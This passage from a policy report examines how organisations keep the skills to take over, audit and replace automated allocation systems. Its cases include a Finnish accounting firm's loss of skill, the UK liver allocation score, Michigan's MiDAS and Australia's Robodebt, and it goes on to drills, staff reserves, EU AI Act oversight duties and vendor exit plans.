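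In 2015, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system because they wanted fewer separate systems. The accountants asked for some features in the new system but could not list everything the old one had done. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the firm left out the function that recorded differences between accounting and tax depreciation, as a "luxury feature". Months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why the figures did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences, because the accountants had not known that anyone needed to.

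Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with four feedback loops.

| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Burdensome work → close attention → more skill, after a delay → less burdensome work |
| Reliance | Burdensome work → more reliance on the program → less burdensome work |
| Individual skill erosion | More reliance → complacent staff → less attention → less skill → work that is harder to do → more reliance |
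| Organisational skill erosion | More reliance → better results → complacent managers → less enforcement of training → less attention → less skill → more reliance |

Reliance tends to displace mindfulness because a program lightens the work at once, while skill takes time to build. The loss of skill is hard to see while the program is running, since nobody has to do the work that has become harder. The individual loop resembles the delegation equations of Park and colleagues. In the organisational loop, managers can also weaken the safeguards because everything is going well, which those equations leave out.

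The firm did have safeguards. One accountant was responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, and the program could explain its calculations. But the others rarely opened the explanations, and one stopped paying attention in training because she knew the program would take any new rule into account. The firm encouraged outside training but did not require it or test anyone's skills. Soon after the managers dropped the program, the accountant responsible for it left.

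### How the firm recovered

The accountants could still open old client records in the discontinued program. They copied its tax form into a spreadsheet and worked backwards from the results to the rules. They also studied the law, solved example cases in workshops and wrote manuals for their successors. Managers made outside training compulsory. For the hardest cases, the firm paid consultants from the company that had sold it the program.

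By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. They could learn from experts who still worked for the program's vendor and from courses at the local chamber of commerce. An organisation that built its own allocator might have no vendor to teach its staff.

The evidence comes mainly from interviews. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after their years with the program, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found only three people who had used both systems. One of the three had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. The firm used the program for over a decade according to the earlier paper, but for seven years according to the later one.

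Keeping the program would also have avoided the disruption. The accountants wanted its functions back, and the firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive work again. Their team leader was glad they understood the task better, but he still thought the firm should automate because profit margins were so thin.

### Comparing the four takeovers

| | Australia | Ukraine | Southwest | Accounting firm |
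|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Five days from the first directions to the suspension | None, though the attackers had been inside for months | Several days of storm forecasts | Managers planned the change, but errors surfaced months later |
| Surviving skill | Strong, with the engine still running | Strong | Strong, but too slow by hand | Weak among most of the accountants |
| Scale | Up to 4,945 MW directed in a day | About 225,000 customers | About 16,900 cancelled flights | One accounting task for the firm's clients |
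| Authority to intervene | AEMO could order plants to run and suspend the market | The companies controlled their own breakers | The airline could cancel its own flights | Managers chose the software, and accountants could only ask for changes |
| Recovery time | Nine days of suspension | About six hours for power, months for control systems | Just over a week | About two years, with skills still improving |

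Authority mattered most in Australia, because AEMO did not own the power stations it needed. Their owners were withdrawing capacity to save fuel or avoid losses, so an appeal for voluntary help would probably have failed. When it had time, AEMO asked for offers before issuing directions, but it still had to issue hundreds of notices.

Several of these organisations coped by doing a simpler version of the job. AEMO stopped calculating market prices and used a schedule. Southwest flew a third of its scheduled flights. Ukrainian companies restored power before they restored remote control. The accounting firm could not simplify its work, because tax law required complete and correct figures.

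When an allocator's full calculation is too complex for people to do, the most realistic fallback may be a simpler calculation. If a welfare agency's software failed, for example, clerks could pay each recipient the same amount as last month. That would be quick, and most families could still buy food. But people who had just lost their jobs would get nothing, and the payments would become less accurate every month, so the agency would need to decide beforehand how long it could continue.

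### What famous failures leave out

These cases can't show how often takeovers succeed, because the public hears mostly about the ones that go badly. Suppose organisations take over from their software 1,000 times and cope well 950 times. If someone publishes accounts of half the failures but only one in a hundred successes, readers will find about 25 failures and 10 successes. They would conclude that takeovers fail about 70 percent of the time, when the true figure is 5 percent.

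The bias can also make the problem look smaller than it is. The Australian and Ukrainian cases are well documented partly because the organisations were still working and investigators could interview skilled staff about what they had done. An agency that lost both its records and its experts might leave no useful account. Errors that nobody has noticed are also missing, which is a serious gap for allocation systems that keep running but give money or organs to the wrong people.

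The cases also don't include one in which people had to run a critical allocator by hand after twenty years without practice, the combination that matters most for the long-term question. AEMO's staff had the engine, Southwest's schedulers did their job every day, and the accountants had been away from manual work for at most about seven years, if the later paper is right.

A single case can still refute a general claim. Southwest shows that skilled staff may be unable to take over, and the accounting firm shows that a program can work almost perfectly while its users lose the ability to do the work without it. The researchers found the firm by chance during a broader study of automation in accounting, not because it was well known. But they could see the loss only because managers had withdrawn the program. Other firms may have lost the same skill and never needed it, or dropped similar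 software and found that their accountants still knew what to do.

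## Cases in which the system ran but allocated wrongly

Southwest's passengers knew within hours that something had gone wrong, because their planes did not leave. But when a system keeps running and allocates wrongly, each person who loses out sees only their own letter or long wait, and usually cannot tell whether the same thing happened to anyone else. Meanwhile, the operator may be tracking a measure that is improving.

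Even an operator who looks for harm may need years to find it. About 950 adults a year join the routine waiting list for a liver transplant in the United Kingdom. Suppose a new ranking rule raised their risk of dying or becoming too ill for surgery within a year from 10 to 12 percent. A standard statistical test would need about 3,800 patients from before the change and 3,800 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would take four years for that many new patients to join the list, and longer to detect the harm if it fell on one small group.

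### Ranking patients for a donor liver

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, began using a score to rank liver patients in March 2018. Before that, doctors at each transplant centre mostly chose among their own patients. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) traces the score to a working group set up in 2013. The group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. In 2014 it recommended ranking patients by *transplant benefit*, which is how long a patient is expected to live with a particular donor liver minus how long they are expected to live without a transplant.

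The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes this as a compromise between two other goals. Treating the sickest patients first means fewer people die waiting, but some recipients may not live long afterwards. If doctors instead choose the patients who would live longest with a new liver, the sickest are more likely to die waiting. Most countries rank patients by need, partly because doctors can predict who will die without a transplant better than how long someone will survive after one.

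For each donated liver, a computer scores patients across the country, and NHSBT offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. That patient's surgeons can refuse it, but they cannot give it to someone else on their list.

NHSBT does not use the score for every transplant. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed have priority. A random tenth of the remaining livers goes to people with less common conditions, whom NHSBT ranks mainly by waiting time. The score applies only to livers from donors whose brains have died. If the donor died when their heart stopped, the liver goes to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

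### What a five-year window leaves out

When NHSBT designed the scheme, it had little long-term data, so the score counts only the next five years:

score = expected time alive in the next five years with this liver − expected time alive in the same five years without a transplant

Suppose two patients match the same liver. The figures below are invented, but the five-year predictions are close to real ones for people of these ages.

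| Years | Patient A, aged 62 | Patient B, aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Alive in the next five, with the liver | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Alive in the next five, without a transplant | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| **Score** | **3.7** | **1.9** |
| Total remaining life with the liver | 12 | 35 |
| Total remaining life without a transplant | 0.7 | 3 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **11.3** | **32** |

Patient A gets the liver, although patient B would gain almost three times as many years from it. The score counts only B's first five years and leaves out the thirty or so after that.

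That does not yet make the decision wrong, because B may get the next liver. If each patient's risk of death is steady, A has about an 11 percent chance of dying during a month's wait and B has about 3 percent. A month's wait therefore shortens A's life by about 1.2 years on average, and B's by about 1.0. But if patients like A keep arriving, B could be passed over for a year. Her chance of dying then reaches about 29 percent, and the expected loss exceeds 9 years. Waiting does not in itself raise her score, so she moves up mainly by getting sicker.

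### Fewer deaths and two groups of losers

At first the scheme seemed to do what its designers wanted. Short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. More livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and the death rate on the list became roughly equal across ages.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports less encouraging results. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the scheme the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, so it was worse than before in at least one year, which the pandemic may partly explain. Survival in the year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

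The first group to lose out was patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant's (NHSBT) own monitoring committee was concerned that few of them were receiving offers. Their livers often still work fairly well, which may have led the model to predict that they could manage without a transplant. NHSBT records that its liver advisory group agreed in November 2019 to set up a working unit to examine the effect of updating the numbers behind the score. The new numbers took effect in October 2022.

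In March 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) made the argument in The Lancet, a medical journal, and called for transparency. In May, NHSBT made another change to the updated model, which had treated being in hospital as a significant predictor of survival. After discussing it with the monitoring committee, NHSBT set the effect of that factor to zero. In July, Attia, Rowe and Harrison replied to other doctors on the journal's letters page.

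The five researchers who wrote the letter then studied the effect of age with four others. They calculated scores for 1,808 patients whom doctors in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, using made-up but representative data where they needed it. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 by the usual blood-test measures, but their scores were nearly twice as high.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
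|---|---|---|
| Alive in the next five years without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Alive in the next five years with one | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Both groups were near the five-year maximum of 1,826 days once they had a new liver, so almost all of the difference in scores came from the first row. The five-year window leaves out what younger patients would gain later, but it did not create this gap. A longer window would not correct the first row if the prediction there is wrong.

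The researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list records might limit the accuracy of the score. Records of survival on the list end when a patient gets a transplant, and doctors used to choose the sickest patients first, so the records may make waiting look safer than it was for some groups. The researchers also found that some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were sick enough to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not favour either age group.

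But older patients may in fact die sooner at the same level of disease. If more of them were dying on the list before 2018, equal death rates are an improvement. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) gives NHSBT staff and liver doctors' own evaluation of the scheme. The two sides disagree partly about statistics and partly about what a fair scheme should achieve, and better statistics cannot settle the second question.

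Death rates also leave out the suffering of people who survive a long wait. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes someone who waited more than three years and became too ill to work: "I wasn't living; I was existing." NHSBT's main measure counts this patient as a success because they survived.

According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, some doctors worked around the score by using the livers they could still allocate themselves for patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. This helped those patients, but it also made the score look less harmful than it would have been on its own.

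### What the review decided

NHSBT reviewed the whole scheme, and in March 2025 it asked patients for their views (British Liver Trust, *Your voice matters*, 2025). The patient groups replied in April that the five-year window underestimated the benefit for younger people. They also wanted independent experts to review the calculation, and wanted quality of life to be taken into account.

The draft recommendations came in September 2025. As PSC Support summarises them, NHSBT should replace the score with a simpler one based on need, stop using age without adjustment, and consider quality of life. The recommendations also call for a way for patients to appeal against their priority and a tool for calculating scores. According to the draft, NHSBT had not carried out some adjustments its advisers had agreed on more than five years earlier.

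Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported in December that the committee had finished the review and that Ian Rowe, who had co-written the Lancet letter, and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. The announcement gave no date for a new score, and the allocation rules NHSBT had issued in October still described ranking by transplant benefit.

NHSBT has since shown that it can change a rule quickly once it decides to. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had been waiting five times longer than adults for a heart, because they ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. On 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHSBT announced that children would get much higher priority from the following week. This change moved a group up a queue, which is easier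 than estimating a new survival model.

### Averaged incomes in Michigan and Australia

Unlike the liver score, which involves a real dispute about fairness, two automated systems for policing welfare payments were plainly wrong because both made the same arithmetic mistake.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each. She is unemployed for the other 13, truthfully reports no income and receives benefits. A program that has only her yearly total divides it by 26 and records $1,000 of income in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the program calculates that she was overpaid by $500 in each fortnight she received benefits and owes $6,500, when she owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people whose pay never changes, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim.

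Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. According to a 2019 federal appeals court decision, the program spread a claimant's income over a period and treated a mismatch with the weekly reports as possible fraud. It then sent questions to the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any staff member seeing the case. The penalty was four times the debt, so in one example a woman would have owed $32,500 before interest.

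The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and reversed 93 percent of them. Some of these claimants may still have been overpaid, but by mistake rather than through fraud. A wider review in 2017 brought the number of wrong findings to more than 40,000. Findings in which staff had played some part were wrong less often, but still 44 percent of the time.

Claimants and their lawyers noticed the errors first. Many claimants learned they had been accused of fraud only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline for an appeal had passed. The agency had less reason to worry, because the penalties increased one of its funds from a few million dollars to more than $150 million. It stopped letting the program decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, four months after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court.

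Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, was much larger. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' fortnightly reports with yearly income figures from the tax office, and in 2016 it moved the process online. Staff had previously used averages of yearly income too, but had also asked employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips themselves, sometimes from several years earlier, or accept the average. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The legal fault was that an average could not prove that someone owed money. Some of these people did owe something, so nobody can give an error rate as simple as Michigan's.

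A royal commission reported in 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way did not fit the law. Officials went ahead without changing the law, and the government counted the expected debts as savings in its budget.

Later warnings failed for other reasons. In early 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed nor applied his reasoning to other cases. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme that year, but the royal commission later found that officials had misled his office. When a recipient took the government to court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could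 rule. A second recipient continued her case, and that November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

### The time to correction

The table lists the two complaints about the liver scheme separately. The warnings it shows are the earliest documented ones, but the people affected had often noticed the problems sooner.

| | Liver score, cancer patients | Liver score, age | MiDAS | Robodebt |
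|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | March 2018 | March 2018 | October 2013 | 2015, online from 2016 |
| First documented warning | By November 2019, monitoring committee | By May 2024, researchers | By April 2015, lawsuit | Late 2014, government lawyers |
| Official admission | November 2019, agreed to review access | September 2025, draft review | December 2016, published error rate | November 2019, conceded in court |
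| Change of rule | October 2022 | In preparation in December 2025 | August 2015 | November 2019 |
| Redress | None for a missed liver | None for a missed liver | Refunds by 2017, $20 million settlement in 2022 | Refunds from 2020, settlements in 2021 and 2025 |
| Warning to change | About 3 years | More than 18 months | 4 months | About 5 years |

Michigan did best by this measure, but it had been using MiDAS to accuse people for 18 months before the lawsuit, so *d* was several times as long as *r* in the sum based on Collingridge's criteria. Michigan also changed its rule more than a year before it published the error rate, so people already falsely accused had to keep fighting the accusations.

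### Technical, legal and institutional delay

The technical work took little time in either welfare case. Ending the use of an average as proof required no new technology. In Australia, officials spent nearly all of the five years ignoring advice, keeping rulings from spreading and avoiding a judgment. In Michigan, most of the legal delay came after the change. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2019 whether claimants had sued in time, and in 2022 whether they could seek damages from the state. The $20 million settlement came nine years after MiDAS started.

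Some of the delay in the liver scheme was technical. Statisticians need years of records to estimate five-year survival, and doctors' choices during the pandemic made those records harder to interpret. PSC Support also called for computer systems that could handle agreed changes. But NHSBT could act quickly. When it updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme altered how many patients appeared in the rankings, and NHSBT removed the change after eight days.

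The following March, as the pandemic spread, NHSBT let centres give livers to any suitable patient instead of only the named one. They worked this way until July and carried out 140 routine adult transplants. Doctors therefore showed that they could use this fallback, at least for a few months, while most of them still remembered the old system.

The obvious remedy for a computing error is to restore the previous version. Changing the weight given to age takes longer, and probably should, because NHSBT first has to choose between patients, and whoever loses will have a fair complaint. A five-year delay in making changes the advisers have already agreed on is harder to defend.

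### What helped people find and fix the errors

Published rules helped outsiders most in the liver case. Specialists could calculate the score, so the Edinburgh researchers could test it on patients they knew and use NHSBT's regular reports for comparison. They needed hospital records that a patient could never have obtained, but no new audit law. The patient groups still could not tell how much weight each factor carried.

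In Michigan and Australia, appeals corrected individual decisions but didn't change the rule behind them. An agency can quietly cancel the debts of people who complain and keep collecting from everyone else. Appeals would give better warning of a faulty rule if the tribunal published its reasons and someone counted how often it overturned the same kind of decision. Liver patients had no way to appeal their rank until the draft review proposed one.

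Somebody also needs the authority and a reason to change the rule. NHSBT's advisers could revise the score, and the monitoring committee had raised the problem affecting cancer patients within two years of the launch. The welfare agencies had the authority too, but they measured success by the money they recovered, so they had little reason to change the method until courts made it expensive to defend.

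All three systems were simple by the standards of modern AI. A casual worker could spot the averaging error with a payslip and a calculator, and the liver score is a set of statistical formulas with a limited number of factors. In a learned model, there might be no single line containing the mistake. Outsiders could still test the model by changing only a patient's age and comparing the rankings, if the operator let them run it, as AEMO does with its dispatch engine. But they would have to suspect age first, and a model can pick up the same pattern from other details, such as how many years a patient's medical records go back.

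## Rules, drills and reserves meant to keep the capacity

The Edinburgh researchers could test the liver score because they still understood the medicine and had patients' records. Such skills and access can disappear if nobody pays to keep them, so some regulators, professions and armed forces have rules or drills meant to preserve them. Most of these measures help people repair a system, fewer help them audit one, and very few help them redesign one.

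### Restarting a power grid

Electricity companies have some of the most developed drills for repair. After a total blackout, most power stations can't start, because their own pumps and fans need electricity. A few, called *black-start* stations, can start without outside power. Staff use them to energise lines and start other stations, then reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand balanced.

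The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets rules for restoring power after a blackout in a standard called EOP-005. Grid operators must train control-room staff in restoration every year and test each black-start station at least once every three years. They must also verify at least every five years that the whole plan would work, which they can do by computer simulation. Simulation is reasonable because a full test would mean cutting off customers, but it includes only the faults its designers thought of.

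In 2017, NERC and federal regulators reviewed how a group of utilities would restore power without the computers that normally show the state of the grid. The reviewers concluded that the utilities could still do it but would need more time and people. Whether people can do the work without the usual system is the right question to ask about a fallback, but the reviewers relied on plans and interviews and did not watch anyone do it.

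Every two years, NERC also runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities respond to simulated attacks. Its public reports list lessons, for example about backup communications. They don't include the number of participants that would have restored power in time, which would be the most useful figure here.

A real blackout on 28 April 2025 provided a better test. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday, and by about four the next morning operators had restored both transmission networks, using black-start stations and electricity from France and Morocco. Control-room staff still had their computers, so the blackout did not show whether they could have restored power without them. A restoration drill also does not test whether a dispatch engine has been choosing the right power stations.

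### Flying by hand and navigating by the stars

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no good way to tell how often pilots did so. Since 2019, airline pilots have also had to practise in simulators for situations such as unreliable speed readings, and to fly some arrivals and departures by hand.

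The simulator rule is stronger because an instructor can see whether the pilot copes. The 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study still flew well by hand but did much worse at navigating and working out which instrument to trust, so advice that only increases hand-flying would preserve the skill that needs the least help. Training with false instrument readings comes closer to teaching what those pilots lacked, if the failures come as a surprise.

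The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s, after satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary. It brought lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signal. An officer with a sextant, a clock and printed tables can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough for the open ocean but not for entering a harbour. The Navy could revive the skill easily because merchant officers had never stopped learning it.

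The Navy does not appear to have published how well its officers navigate by the stars a few years after the course. After only a few hours of lessons, they may remember little more than that it can be done. That still has some value, because they would know which tables to look for.

### A reserve of critical workers

Pilots and naval officers already work for organisations that train them. In November 2026, RAND proposed similar training for civilian work that AI may take over. It would create a reserve of people who could keep essential services running if the AI failed. Governments would fund training places, pay experienced workers to stay and have them write down their procedures. Reservists would renew their certificates periodically and take part in drills, as members of the National Guard do.

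RAND's main reason is that nobody knows which jobs AI will replace, or when. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton recommended that hospitals stop training radiologists, and ten years later hospitals still need them. Such forecasts can discourage people from training long before AI can do the work, as Kulveit and colleagues also warned. A public commitment to keep people in certain jobs would make those careers less risky, even if the forecast later turned out to be right.

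RAND would decide who belongs in the reserve by starting from a list of 55 "National Critical Functions" from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Each function depends on particular workers, such as grid dispatchers, water-treatment operators and emergency doctors. States could begin with pilots in which officials collect documents about a critical function, map its steps and identify the skills each step needs. States would also need a human-led fallback for every critical system they had automated.

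Nobody has tested this reserve. The proposal gives no cost, staff size or performance standard. A pilot that produced a manual and a list of certified workers could look successful even if those workers had never run the service without the software.

A useful standard would specify how much of the service staff had to deliver. The US president's science advisers, PCAST (2024), proposed setting "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. For a welfare agency, the objective might be to pay 95 percent of existing claimants at least last month's amount within ten days. Staff could then try to meet it in a drill with copied records, and anyone could see whether they had succeeded.

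The Carnegie agenda by Pendleton and colleagues, published a month after RAND's proposal, addresses federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies, and draws on practices that have made earlier technologies safer to adopt. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene while something was going wrong. They argue that the AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost of making infrastructure more resilient. That is a reason to require resilience measures in new projects now, while investors are eager, instead of asking a struggling water company to pay for them in ten years.

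### Oversight as a legal duty

The most ambitious rule for audit is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand the output, override it and stop the system. High-risk systems include many of those that assess creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or keep electricity and water supplies safe. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the Act still permits fully automated operation. But the people who oversee it must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

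None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to ensure that companies had technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

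That is a fair reason, since a company can't easily prove it has adequate oversight if nobody has defined "adequate". But operators are installing systems in the meantime. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. This gives private operators a reason to postpone redesigning old systems, since they could avoid the duties by doing so.

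The Act may also not cover some of the allocation systems that have done the most harm, because it is not meant to apply to software that only follows rules written by people. It probably excludes programs like those that averaged incomes in Michigan and Australia, and it might exclude a conventional dispatch engine.

Even where the duty applies, the overseers may not have time to perform it. Suppose an allocator makes 10,000 decisions a day and flags 5 percent of them for review. Five officials who each work seven hours a day have about four minutes per case. That is enough time to read a summary, but not to find an old payslip or call an employer. Nobody reviews the other 9,500 decisions, so mistakes in ordinary-looking cases would go unnoticed.

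People may be poor at overseeing algorithms even when they have more time. In 2022, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded from existing research that people mostly could not provide the oversight those policies relied on. Many of Michigan's fraud findings that involved its staff were also wrong, which fits his conclusion.

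Airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag, and supervisors count how often the screeners notice. A regulator could similarly test the officials who review a benefits system's decisions by planting 100 wrong decisions a year among the real ones and stopping them before they affected anyone. If the officials caught only 20, the agency would know that its oversight was mostly ineffective.

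Illinois's SB 315 provides for AI audits from 2028. How much an audit helps depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checked only a developer's safety procedures would not discover that a welfare agency using the developer's model was underpaying large families. To find that, someone would also have to check the agency's payments.

### Guidance on skills and sensors

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Cyber security agencies from seven countries contributed to the guidance, which is for companies that use AI with operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as water treatment.

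CISA and its partner agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against a source other than AI, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. This is good advice, because a second AI might make the same mistake. The agencies also want companies to write clear procedures for taking over from the AI, and to ask before buying AI whether an established tool would do the job. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

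The advice helps with repair and, to a lesser extent, audit. It is voluntary, and its recommendation to keep up staff skills sets no required hours or pass mark, so a company could follow it by showing employees a video once a year.

Smaller companies may not have anyone to train. CSET found that differences in money and staff strongly affect how well infrastructure companies can manage AI risks, and recommended helping the poorer ones with both. Government expertise is also limited. At a conference in June 2026, a member of Congress expressed concern about staff cuts at CISA, according to SC Media's *Industry, government leaders call for faster workforce adaptation in AI era*. He and another speaker also warned employers against hiring fewer beginners as AI takes over routine work.

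### Keeping the option to replace a system

An organisation that can operate, repair and audit its allocator may still be unable to change it if a supplier controls the code. Most British infrastructure operators buy AI rather than build it, according to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a summary of a paper by the technology trade body techUK. They have the most bargaining power before they sign the contract, so that is the easiest time to ask for the right to leave it.

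An operator's contract could require the supplier to hand over the source code, or to leave a copy with a third party that would release it if the supplier went out of business. If the system uses a learned model, the operator would also need the trained model, its training data and the training program. The operator can't rely on these copies until someone outside the supplier has built a working system from them. It could pay a rival company to try this every few years, which would also show what only the supplier's staff knew.

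Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and other financial companies must have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, and must test those plans. The EU's Data Act also obliges cloud providers to help customers switch to a rival. Banks rarely publish how their exit tests went, so outsiders can't tell whether the plans would work. If every bank planned to move to the same rival, that rival probably wouldn't have room for them all at once.

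A law can also give an allocator an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep it. A deadline helped with the year 2000 repair, but that deadline was built into the computers, and no legislature could extend it. American surveillance law is a more realistic comparison. Congress attached an expiry date to the power that intelligence agencies used to collect phone records in bulk, and renewed that power several times. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, Congress used the next deadline to end the bulk collection.

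Expiry dates can force a real decision, at least when legislators have learned something new and can do without the programme. A country can't do without electricity dispatch, so legislators with no alternative will renew the system that runs it, whatever they think of it. An expiry date may work better on a part that people can replace, such as the table of penalty factors or the weight a score gives to age. The system would keep running, but every five years officials would have to publish the numbers, hear objections to them and approve them again. There is little evidence about how well this would work for allocation systems, and officials might come to treat the renewal as a formality.

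### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Replacing an allocator does not remove all its effects. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that a failed AI system can leave behind wrong records, routines that assume the system still exists, and staff who can no longer do the work. It can also leave victims uncompensated, the public distrustful, and nobody responsible for putting things right.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model from 2013 to 2019 to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The model treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Correcting the harm required compensating the families as well as stopping the model, and that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

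Frimpong's other example, a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it penalised women's applications, is much weaker evidence. No public record shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect is an inference.

He proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. The organisation would first preserve its past decisions, then look for records that still contain its classifications, ask whether staff could do the old job competently today, and name someone responsible for the remaining harm. This would have helped the Finnish accounting firm, which dropped its program before learning that its staff couldn't do the old job. The question about staff is even more useful before the withdrawal, when the organisation can still delay it.

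Nobody has tested the checklist, and Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt it voluntarily. An organisation that documented its failures would be giving evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it, while its competitors stayed silent. He therefore wants regulators or large customers to require the checklist, and he wants people who report failures honestly to have some legal protection, as they do in aviation.

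### What a reserve is worth

Whether to keep a reserve of staff is partly a question of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the automated system fails in a given year, *L* the loss for each day without it, and *T* the number of days by which the reserve would shorten the failure. The reserve is worth its cost if

yearly cost < p × L × T

A reserve can keep its value even as better automation makes failures rarer, because if people also forget how to do the job, each failure lasts longer without a reserve. The table compares an early system with a more reliable one that has been running for years. It assumes a loss of $10 million a day.

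| | Early system | More reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure, *p* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Days the reserve saves, *T* | 2 | 30 |
| Yearly value of the reserve | 0.2 × *L* | 0.3 × *L* |
| Value if *L* is $10 million | $2 million | $3 million |

Failures have become ten times rarer, but the reserve is worth 50 percent more. If it costs $2.5 million a year, it was a waste of money before the software improved and is a good investment now. Closing it because of the improvement would be a mistake.

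The result depends on how much *T* grows. With *p* at 0.01, the reserve becomes more valuable than it was at the start only if it saves more than 20 days. If it saved 10, it would be half as valuable as at the start. An organisation could estimate *T* by timing two teams in a drill, one from the reserve and one from the ordinary staff, but few seem to have tried.

The formula also assumes that the reserve works. If it has only a 50 percent chance of working when needed, the $3 million falls to $1.5 million. A drill that raises that chance can therefore be worth more than its cost, even though it saves nothing on the day it is held. But the loss may grow with each day of a long failure. A hospital with three days of generator fuel suffers much more on the fourth day than on the first, so a reserve that prevented a fourth day of failure would be worth more than the average suggests.

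### Why private operators spend too little

A private operator might reject a reserve that would benefit society. Suppose the more reliable system belongs to an electricity company, and only $1 million of the daily loss falls on the company while its customers bear the rest. The reserve is then worth $3 million a year to society but only $300,000 to the company. If it costs $1 million, a profit-seeking company will not pay for it.

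This is worse because failures are rare. If the yearly chance of failure is 1 percent, a manager who stays for five years has a 95 percent chance of leaving before one happens. She can close the reserve, report the saving and probably never have to explain the decision. Over thirty years the chance of at least one failure is 26 percent, but other managers will be in charge for most of that time.

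Companies may also train too few staff because they count on borrowing from each other or worry about losing the people they train. Grid operators avoid this problem for black-start stations by paying owners to keep the stations ready and recovering the money through electricity charges. A regulator could fund human reserves in the same way and withhold the payment if staff failed a surprise drill.

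### The case against reserves

RAND admits that redundancy is inefficient, and it could be expensive. If each of the 55 critical functions needed 1,000 reservists at $20,000 a year each, the United States would spend $1.1 billion a year. These numbers are only illustrative. The list of critical functions could also be hard to limit, because every profession would have a reason to call itself critical and a government would find it hard to remove one. The money might do more good if it were spent on making the software less likely to fail or on a second supplier.

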